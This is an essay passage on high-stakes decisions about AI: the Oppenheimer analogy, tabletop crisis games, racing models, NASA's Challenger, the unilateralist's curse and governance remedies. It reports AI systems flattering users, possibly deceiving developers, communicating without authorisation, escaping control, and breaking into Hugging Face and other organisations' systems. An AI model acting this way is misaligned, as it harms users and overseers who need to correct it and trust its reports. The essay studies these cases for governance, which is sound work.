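Truman's ignorance fits officials better than it fits the heads of AI companies, who already know the danger. Pillay (2025), in *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*, recalls that Sam Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in 2015. In 2023 Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They are closer to Oppenheimer, who understood the bomb as well as anyone and still recommended using it. Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, told Pillay that some chief executives now face an "Oppenheimer moment", in which the builders of a technology realise that they are losing control of it.

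The atomic bomb also differs from AI in how well its effects were understood and how easily its use could be stopped. After the first test, physicists knew roughly what a bomb would do to a city. No one has a comparable measurement of what a misaligned AI system would do, and experts who have seen the same evidence disagree about whether it would do anything terrible at all. Truman could stop the bombing with one instruction, because only his government had bombs and using one took an aircraft and an order. A president who halted AI development in the United States would not stop it in China, and no single order could take back the research work that companies are gradually delegating to their models.

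The comparison may be too pessimistic in one respect. Leaders who believe that an AI could escape control and kill the people who built it have a selfish reason for caution that Truman lacked when he used the bomb on Japan.

### Playing the president in an AI crisis

Researchers have also asked people to play leaders in exercises. The longest-running series, Intelligence Rising, began as a free-form exercise in 2018 and became a structured tabletop game a year later. Players run governments, including those of the United States and China, and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all of which are trying to build radically transformative AI. Facilitators oversaw 43 games in the four years to July 2024, and an independent party then interviewed the three facilitators who had led them.

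The facilitators' impression was that players tended to race. Rivals signed agreements, but these were often fragile. The games that ended well almost always involved coordination between sides despite strong reasons to compete. The facilitators also stressed cybersecurity, which is easy to neglect when racing, even though a lead is worth little if a rival can steal it.

RAND, an American research organisation, uses a much shorter format. Its *Day After* exercises last two hours and need no preparation, so busy people can take part. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a version run with four different groups, in which ten to sixteen players acted as the cabinet-level committee that advises the US president on national security. They first faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. In the next turn, set about a week later, they learned that AI agents were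 responsible. The agents were spreading through the world's computers, and nobody controlled them or knew their goals.

Players' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. Those who suspected China wanted responses incompatible with those of players who suspected terrorists or a rogue AI. Many concluded that once the agents had spread so widely, an effective response might be nearly impossible. They wished they had prepared backup systems for power and water, people who could analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly, and a plan for finding compromised machines and shutting them down. They also pointed out that AI companies had most of the necessary expertise and that the government would depend on the owners of the affected networks for information.

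So the players understood that the situation was grave but could not agree on a response until they knew its cause. In situation awareness terms, they had trouble with the facts and their meaning, and a stronger warning about the stakes would not have solved that. The exercise also began after the disaster, so it cannot show whether the same people would have blocked the agents from being released a month earlier.

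*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that used RAND's format with government officials. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, groups of fifteen to twenty senior officials played members of their country's cabinet in a simulated AI crisis. Their reactions are more informative than those of enthusiasts because officials like these might one day advise on a real crisis.

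Another set of games came from the work on *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several co-authors published in April 2025. Its central decision resembles those that OpenAI and Anthropic faced in 2026. A committee learns that the company's best model may be deceiving its developers, while a Chinese rival is only months behind. In one ending the committee continues and humanity loses control, and in the other it slows down. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises while writing the scenario and has run more since.

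Players act as company leaders, governments and the AI systems themselves. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, has described playing the rogue AI for an afternoon. The other players have to decide how far to trust a system whose player may be hiding its real aims, a situation that is much harder to imagine from a written report. Most of what outsiders know about how people play these games comes from such personal accounts, so it's hard to say how often players slow down.

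### Why a game cannot measure the effect of awareness

The designers of a game decide how dangerous its world is. If the rules make a rushed AI likely to go wrong, players who rush will usually lose, and the game will seem to confirm what its designers already believed. In RAND's exercise, fictional staff also gave the players possible responses to discuss, which probably made some choices more likely than others. Players also lose nothing real by being cautious, whereas a real president risks losing an election and a real chief executive risks the company.

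None of these games had a comparison group. To learn whether recognising the stakes changes decisions, researchers would have to randomly assign groups to receive either a full account of the danger or a bland one, then compare what they chose. They would also need to treat each session as one observation, because people in the same room persuade each other.

That means a study needs many groups. If groups were equally likely to choose either of two options, all four of RAND's groups would agree by chance one time in eight. If a better briefing raised the share of groups that choose to slow down from 50 to 70 per cent, detecting that difference by the usual statistical standards would take about 90 sessions with the briefing and 90 without. Girven reports that RAND ran 52 sessions in about a year, but these covered nine different scenarios.

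Games are better at generating ideas. RAND's players noticed that they needed to identify an attacker quickly, and the facilitators of Intelligence Rising noticed that agreements kept breaking down. Researchers can check both ideas against real events without knowing how often players behaved in a particular way.

### What happens when researchers inform real officials

The closest thing to a proper test is a pair of experiments covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, which Jonas Hjort and colleagues report in *How Research Affects Policy* (2021). In one, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations and changed their beliefs when they saw them. In the other, the researchers invited randomly chosen mayors to a session on taxpayer reminder letters, a cheap way to collect more tax. Informing a mayor made the municipality about 10 percentage points more likely to adopt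 the letters.

This is good evidence that information can change what a government does, not only what its leaders say. But the mayors' decision was unusually easy. The letters cost little, earlier trials had shown that they worked, and they brought in money. A mayor who sent them also had no reason to fear that a neighbouring town would gain by not sending them. A minister who hears that AI may be catastrophic has to weigh a disputed forecast against jobs, investment and the risk of falling behind, usually without an existing policy that experts agree would help.

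At World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops, Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville ran experiments on how policymakers, practitioners and researchers change their beliefs. They found evidence of both biases they tested for. Participants responded more to good news than to bad, and they paid too little attention to how uncertain a result was.

A warning about AI is bad news with a very wide margin of error. If the same biases apply, officials will give too little weight to the warning and too much to an optimistic estimate of economic growth. But someone who ignores uncertainty may also overreact to one alarming number, so the two biases may have opposite effects.

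Even a well-founded forecast may not improve decisions. Philip Tetlock and his collaborators have identified "superforecasters" who predict events unusually well, and averaging several of their forecasts works better still. But 80,000 Hours' *Improving decision making in key institutions*, a guide for people choosing a career, says that little is known about whether better forecasting methods improve decisions in large institutions. The best results so far have also been on well-defined questions about the near future, and the arrival of superintelligence is not a question of that kind.

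By May 2025 the campaign group ControlAI had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians, including members of the devolved legislatures, on AI and found that most knew little about it. By its own account, about a third of those it met in the early months backed its campaign, which describes AI as an extinction risk and calls for binding rules on the most powerful systems. The campaign had more than 100 supporters by December 2025.

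The campaign shows that a small group can get elected politicians to say something in public that many would once have found embarrassing. It is much weaker evidence that briefings change minds, because the politicians chose whether to accept a meeting. Suppose that one in ten of those invited was already worried about AI, and that the worried ones were five times as likely as the rest to accept. They would then make up 36 per cent of those briefed. If all of them signed and nobody else did, ControlAI would report that a third of the politicians it briefed had signed, even though it had persuaded none of them.

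A backbencher also risks little by signing, and at the end of 2025 Britain still had no such law. ControlAI could learn more by drawing up a list of politicians, briefing a random half of them first, and comparing the two halves' votes and parliamentary questions before briefing the rest. It would count politicians who refused a meeting in their assigned half, to keep the comparison fair.

### When awareness speeds up a race

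Someone who learns that AI will be immensely powerful may decide to slow down or to get it first. When American officials found out what Claude Mythos Preview could do, for example, they became interested in using it as well as restricting it. RAND's Jim Mitre told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AGI might bring "a significant first-mover advantage" through "a decisive wonder weapon" (Washington Times, 2025). Mitre was urging senators to prepare, but a senator could reasonably have taken his testimony as a reason to hurry.

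The atomic bomb project began with a letter that Szilard drafted and Albert Einstein signed in 1939, urging President Roosevelt to take atomic weapons seriously before Germany built one. Both men understood the stakes better than almost anyone, and they responded by starting a race to build the bomb. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the Manhattan Project once it was clear that Germany had no bomb, but the project carried on, and Japan soon became the target.

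Stalin had known about the American project from spies, but he did not set up a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb until two weeks after the destruction of Hiroshima in August 1945. The bombing made him more eager to have the weapon, while it made Truman more reluctant to use it.

Saunders defines racing as doing something otherwise bad because it is better for the world if you win than if someone else does. A simple model shows that whether this reasoning leads someone to rush depends on whether they fear a catastrophe or a rival's victory more. Suppose a leader who works carefully has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and, if there is none, a 50 per cent chance of beating a rival. Rushing raises that chance of winning to 70 per cent but also raises the chance of catastrophe to *r*. The leader values their own victory at 1, catastrophe at 0 and the rival's victory at 1 − *e*,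 where *e* measures how much they fear the rival. Working carefully is then worth 0.95 × (1 − 0.5*e*), and rushing is worth (1 − *r*) × (1 − 0.3*e*).

| Chance of catastrophe if the leader rushes | The leader rushes if *e* is above |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.24 |
| 15% | 0.45 |
| 25% | 0.80 |
| 35% | 1.07, which means the rival's victory would have to be worse than catastrophe |

Although its numbers are invented, this example shows how awareness of the stakes can make a leader either more or less willing to rush. A briefing about losing control of AI raises the leader's estimate of *r* and makes rushing less attractive. A briefing about what China could do with superintelligence raises their estimate of *e* and makes rushing more attractive. Telling the leader only that everything at stake is a thousand times larger than they thought doesn't change the decision, because both sides of the comparison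 grow by the same factor. If rushing also costs money, however, larger stakes favour it, because the expense becomes small by comparison.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied a fuller model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. They found that the danger increases as the teams learn more about their own and each other's abilities. A team has more to gain from skimping on safety when it knows it is slightly behind than when it doesn't know its position. This result is about knowing who is ahead, not how much is at stake, but many briefings on AI and China contain both kinds of information.

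RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) compares the race to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. If the AI race has that structure, persuading leaders that the stakes are high will not stop them, because each would still gain by going ahead. If both sides came to believe that a rushed AI would probably destroy the winner too, each would prefer to hold back as long as the other did, but they would still need a way to verify that the other was holding back.

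AI leaders' statements fit the racing argument. Amodei told an interviewer in 2025 that almost every decision he makes is "balanced on the edge of a knife", since building too fast risks losing control and building too slowly could let authoritarian countries win. He recognises both dangers, and his company has kept building. But like the claim that nobody can stop alone, this argument is convenient for a company with commercial reasons to hurry. Some of the hurry has more to do with market share than with the fate of the world. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, told Pillay that AI teams had to cut corners several times to beat a competitor to a launch date.

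The evidence for restraint comes mainly from people who learned about the harm itself and could act on their own. Truman could stop the bombing without asking Stalin, and a Brazilian mayor could send letters without asking other mayors. The evidence for racing, from 1939, Stalin and Intelligence Rising, comes from people thinking about what a rival might do. This difference might explain why knowledge of the stakes had such different effects, but there are too few cases to be sure. Researchers could test this explanation by randomly assigning officials to a briefing on either loss of control or the military advantage of being first, then asking them to choose between funding a faster national AI programme and negotiating limits with China.

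## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The eight cases vary in who settled the matter, how long it took and whether anyone could undo the result.

| Case | Formal authority | Effective authority | Time taken | Stakes recognised beforehand? | Reversible? | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI dismisses Altman | Nonprofit board | Staff, with Microsoft's backing | Five days | The distant ones yes, the immediate ones no | Yes | Altman returned; three of the four directors left the board |
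| Flattering ChatGPT update | OpenAI's leadership | Probably product leaders | Unknown; three days to begin withdrawal | No | The update yes, harm to users no | Update withdrawn, but an earlier flattering version stayed until August; lawsuits |
| Chip sales to China | Commerce Department, president | Trump on permission, Beijing on delivery | Eight months from H20 ban to H200 approval | Partly | The rule yes, delivered chips no | Large approvals, much smaller deliveries; Nvidia has stopped shipping |
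| Pentagon and Anthropic | Defence secretary; Anthropic over its own terms | Hegseth and Trump | Three months of talks, then a three-day ultimatum | Yes, by both sides | Yes | Pentagon still excludes Claude; courts disagree |
| Mythos Preview withheld | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Apparently the same | Six weeks from first internal use | Yes | Yes | Defenders found flaws faster than they fixed them; rivals caught up |
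| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 forced offline | Commerce secretary | Trump and a few senior officials | About a day | For hacking yes, for allies hardly | Yes | Both back within three weeks; White House informally vets releases |
| OpenAI slows Astra, shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Leadership; a board committee can halt releases | Leadership | Four weeks from warning to Astra's release; unknown for GPT-6.1 | Yes | Yes | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on sale, GPT-6.1 cancelled |
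| AI research handed to AI models | Chief executives | Research leads and engineers | No single decision | In general yes, at each step no | Each step yes, the whole less and less | Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research, by its own estimate |

Eight cases are too few for statistics, and they aren't a representative sample. Each came to light through a lawsuit, a leak, a government order or a company's own announcement. Decisions that nobody noticed seldom become public in these ways, so the table probably underrepresents them.

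Even so, the decisions people made in the greatest hurry were mostly easy to reverse. The two changes that will be hardest to undo happened gradually, as officials approved chips one licence at a time and engineers handed over research one task at a time. Ideally, people would give the most attention to decisions they can't reverse.

Recognising the stakes didn't reliably slow decisions. Anthropic took six weeks to decide what to do with a model it considered dangerous, while officials who feared a later model took about a day to decide.

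Formal authority was enough when those who held it could also carry out the decision or punish anyone who refused. OpenAI's managers could stop a training run, and Lutnick could threaten Anthropic with criminal penalties. But the board that dismissed Altman needed employees to stay, and American officials could not make Beijing accept chips.

Many of the decision-makers also got their information from sources with an interest in the result. Trump discussed chip sales with the man selling them, and Anthropic asked Claude how much of the company's research it was leading.

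### Four ways of deciding badly

| What went wrong | Clearest case | Cases that partly fit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed that there was a decision to make | AI research handed to AI models | OpenAI's unmonitored tests before the Hugging Face incident |
| People noticed the decision but misclassified it | The ChatGPT update, which OpenAI saw as routine | Altman's dismissal, which directors saw as a change of management; the H20 sales, which officials saw largely as trade |
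| People recognised the stakes but rushed or left out experts | The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic; Altman's dismissal |
| People understood the stakes but incentives won | Companies that warn about automated research and carry on with it | OpenAI's choice to keep the flattering March version of GPT-4o; arguably the H200 sales |

Outsiders can't easily tell whether someone misclassified a decision or gave in to an incentive, because calling a decision routine can be a convenient way to avoid examining it. The table doesn't include Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview or OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. In both cases the company recognised the danger and gave up some revenue, though it had other good models to sell.

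The June order shows how haste can muddle the reasons for a decision. Officials gave three explanations, and Reuters (2026) found a fourth in Lutnick's letter to Amodei, which cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would deploy the models. Bove (2026) observed in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the models' return put things back where they had been two weeks earlier, except that Anthropic had promised to cooperate more closely with the government.

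### How NASA got used to damaged seals

The best-known research on how people stop noticing a dangerous decision concerns the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped past the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle launched at 36°F (2°C).

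A presidential commission portrayed NASA's managers as having broken rules and knowingly taken a chance to keep to the schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan began with the same view, because she was looking for a case of organisational misconduct. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how an archive of more than 122,000 pages changed her mind by showing that the actions she had thought were violations followed NASA's rules.

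Diane Vaughan found the same sequence across shuttle launches. Engineers discovered O-ring damage, treated it as a sign of danger, analysed it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The shuttle then flew safely, and the decision became a precedent for accepting later damage. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance.

In 1985, after extensive damage on one flight, managers placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters. The project manager waived it before each of that year's remaining flights. At NASA, a constraint required an extra review, and a waiver recorded that the review had justified an exception, but the commission thought he was ignoring a safety rule.

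Vaughan gives two reasons why this went on for so long. The first is that engineers had absorbed the priorities of an agency short of money and time. One of them told investigators that "no one has to tell you that schedule is important" when colleagues are working through the weekend. The second is that information about risk was condensed as it moved up through the levels of review. Day-long arguments and thick packs of charts at the lowest level became ten minutes and two pages at the top.

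The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, said NASA had been playing Russian roulette, because each safe flight made it more willing to launch again. Vaughan replies that the engineers had analysed the damage and believed the seals were safe. Her account is fairer to them, but Feynman was right about how little the safe flights proved. Shuttles had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch. If each flight had a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, there would still be a 79 per cent chance that all 24 would be safe. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. After the second loss, Columbia in 2003, a woman at a NASA lunch told Vaughan she couldn't believe they had done this again.

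Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who objected most vigorously to the launch, complained that Vaughan made him and his colleagues "sound like puppets". An explanation based on culture can make it seem that nobody could have acted differently. But if the people who caused the disaster were following the rules, telling people to follow the rules won't prevent another.

Something similar may have happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face incident. Not For Private Gain reports that staff noticed unauthorised communication between AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its significance. In late June, responders linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". One employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while." The group is a critic of OpenAI, and anyone who searches backwards from an accident will find warnings. The Challenger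 commission also made the mistake of searching this way. Of the 15 working engineers on a conference call the night before the launch, it took testimony from only the seven who had opposed launching.

### Warnings that arrive and change nothing

Intelligence agencies have long had trouble getting leaders to act on warnings. In her 1962 study of Pearl Harbor, Roberta Wohlstetter found that American officials had plenty of signs of a Japanese attack, but also many that pointed elsewhere, and that only afterwards was it clear which ones mattered. The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that in the best-known intelligence failures, the crucial mistakes came most often from the leaders who received the intelligence and seldom from the people who collected it.

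Leaders who are asked to be more alert will also respond to more false alarms, and then start to discount warnings. In spring 1973, Israel put its forces on alert against an Egyptian attack that did not come. That October, its military intelligence still rated war unlikely the day before Egypt and Syria attacked.

OpenAI's leaders received a warning of this kind in March 2025, when troubled users wrote to them about ChatGPT. After the flattering update, OpenAI said people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of even a year before and had not made a primary focus. Its launch rules suited how people had used ChatGPT earlier. People can misclassify a decision this way without being careless, because the category was right when they adopted it.

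### Small risks, taken many times

Suppose that each of *n* decisions has a probability *p* of ending in disaster. The chance that all of them end safely is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one disaster is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If fifty decisions each carry an independent 1 per cent risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. A disaster becomes more likely than not at the 69th decision. Cutting each risk to 0.1 per cent lowers the chance over fifty decisions to about 5 per cent.

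The formula holds only if the risks are independent, meaning that knowing the result of one decision wouldn't change our estimate of the risk in the next. They aren't independent if all fifty decisions rely on the same safety test. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the test is worthless, in which case each decision carries a 10 per cent risk, and that otherwise the decisions carry no risk. The average risk per decision is still 1 per cent, but the chance of at least one disaster falls from 39 to about 10 per cent. If the test is worthless, however, about five of the fifty decisions will go wrong.

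The expected number of disasters is the same in both examples. When people can recover from the harm, a shared flaw causes as many disasters on average as separate risks do, but more of them happen at once. A shared flaw is less dangerous than fifty separate risks if nobody could recover from even one catastrophe, because it makes at least one less likely.

### When one actor is enough

The same formula applies when several actors can each take the same step. Suppose a step would be harmful, and each of five actors has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it to be good. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent.

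When any one of many people can act alone, the person who acts is often the one who most overestimates the benefit, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. This can happen even if nobody is selfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call it the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In 1859 many people could have released wild rabbits in Australia, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who thought a few rabbits "could do little harm".

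In their model, each actor's estimate of the step's value is its true value plus a random error. If the step is harmful by the size of a typical error, at least one of four actors will take it about half the time. An actor can allow for this without talking to the others by asking how good the step is likely to be if all the others have judged it bad. With four actors, each should go ahead only if the step looks good by about the size of a typical error, a much higher threshold than for someone deciding alone.

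The 41 per cent figure also assumes that the five actors judge independently. AI companies hire from each other and use some of the same tests and evaluators, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If all five always reached the same judgement, the chance that someone takes the step would be 10 per cent. Competition raises the chance. If fear of a rival makes each actor twice as likely to misjudge the step, the chance rises from 41 to 67 per cent. Competition also adds a selfish motive that the model leaves out. Jackson thinks companies behind the leaders, such as Google, SpaceXAI and Meta, have huge incentives to push past safety concerns.

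Of the eight cases, Mythos Preview fits the curse best. Anthropic could withhold its own model, but it could not decide whether other companies released comparable ones. OpenAI soon sold one, and Moonshot later published the weights of another. Both companies may have been right to do so.

The curse works in reverse when any one actor can block a step. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of UN Security Council vetoes. In the June case, testers had approved Fable 5, but a few officials who were more worried about it could stop everyone from using it.

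"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" suggests that actors pool their evidence, distrust their own optimism, or defer to a law or a majority vote. One precedent is from 1974, when American microbiologists agreed to halt work on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines for the research. But national rules alone would leave the same problem between countries, because the most optimistic government could still go ahead.

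Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the obvious objection that acting alone is sometimes right. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, adds Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman. It argues that punishment, loyalty and the fear of standing out already discourage people from acting alone, so a rule of conformity would only slow progress further. That may be true of most science and politics, but it is less persuasive for publishing a model's weights, because publication can't be reversed and companies have strong commercial incentives to publish. One reader advised people to think independently but act together.

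### Remedies and the evidence for them

Researchers have hardly tested the usual remedies on AI companies. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compares five American proposals from industry, campaigners, academics and legislators. Most relied on skilled staff and agreed procedures, but they differed on which techniques reduce risk. The evidence on these remedies therefore comes mainly from the eight cases and from other industries.

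The cases give the most support to thresholds written in advance. OpenAI's Critical level helped to slow Astra, but Not For Private Gain points out that staff had to improvise the accompanying safeguards. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. NASA's launch constraint was also a threshold, but routine waivers made it ineffective. Companies should therefore write into each threshold what happens when a model crosses it and who can grant an exception, and they should publish each exception.

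Naming one person as the owner of each decision would help most where nobody notices there is a decision to make. It would also have helped with the flattering update, since it is still unclear who approved that change. British banks have had to assign responsibilities to named senior managers since 2016. In a 2020 review by the Bank of England, most firms said this had improved behaviour, though they were judging themselves. Vaughan's research suggests one drawback is that an organisation can blame the owner and leave the pressures that produced the mistake unchanged.

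Reviewers without a financial interest can be effective if they also have information and some power. OpenAI's safety committee formally asked for two delays and met no resistance. The three outside directors who voted to dismiss Altman held no equity, but they knew too little and could not keep him from returning. NASA's outside safety regulators were independent but visited rarely, and mostly heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers already thought it was serious. A board can also become less independent over time. Not For Private Gain notes that two new directors on both of OpenAI's boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

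The case for incident reporting is that companies repeat each other's accidents. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained access to other organisations' systems without permission. In aviation, pilots have sent confidential reports of near misses to NASA since 1976, and those who report promptly usually avoid a penalty for unintentional violations. California's SB 53 requires AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, which is soon enough for other companies to learn from an incident but too late to stop an attack in progress.

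Some statistical evidence supports protecting whistleblowers. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found in 2010 that employees had exposed 17 per cent of them, more than auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission had. Most of the employees whose names became known lost their jobs or had their duties changed. SB 53 protects some AI safety staff from retaliation. Whistleblowers act unilaterally, and one could leak something dangerous. A confidential route to a regulator reduces that risk, because the regulator can check a claim before the public hears it.

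The newest proposal is to use AI systems as advisers. Qureshi (2025), in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, hopes for tools to check facts, forecast the effects of a policy, find compromises and verify that each side is keeping an agreement. She would like a few hundred people to work on them, but concedes that companies may build such tools anyway, that the work could speed up the development of dangerous abilities, and that powerful groups might misuse the tools. She considers fact-checkers safer to build than systems good at strategy or persuasion.

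An AI adviser is easiest to trust where people can quickly check its advice, as in chess. Nobody can check a forecast about the first model of a new kind until it is too late to act on the result. When a company asks its own model whether that model is safe, the model's blind spots also affect the assessment. A system from another developer would be a better choice, though two systems trained on similar data may still share some flaws.

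### Delay, secrecy and capture

Extra checks take time. OpenAI said its stricter security rules had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", though it moved safety work to the new systems first. Delay can also be dangerous, for example when defenders are waiting for a tool that attackers will soon have.

Checks are more likely to be worth the delay if they are independent of each other. In the example of fifty decisions, a check that catches half of all disasters reduces the chance of at least one from 39 to 22 per cent. A second check that independently catches half of the rest reduces it to 12 per cent. But if both reviewers read the same test report and miss the same things, the second check adds delay without reducing the chance further. NASA's launch review had four levels and encouraged argument, but it repeatedly approved flights with damaged seals.

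Critics can fairly call the American system for testing models secretive, because its rules are still unpublished. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a full report on a model's hacking ability could help attackers. But reviewers can still publish their conclusions and disclose how much they saw and whether the company could veto the text, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report.

Capture, in which reviewers come to serve the people they review, is harder to prevent. Reviewers may depend on companies for money, information and their next jobs, and a government that controls releases can favour friendly companies. Dividing the power among a company, a regulator and outside evaluators makes capture harder, but if each of them can block a release alone, they will block too many safe ones.

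A sensible compromise is to match the check to how easily people can undo the decision. A company can withdraw a chatbot update within a day, so it needs someone who watches for problems and has the authority to act quickly. Nobody can take back published weights or exported chips, so an independent review beforehand is worth weeks of delay. The hardest case is the gradual handover of research to AI models, because each step looks easy to undo. Reviews would have to happen on set dates or when automation reaches a measured level, because there is no launch date to tie them to.
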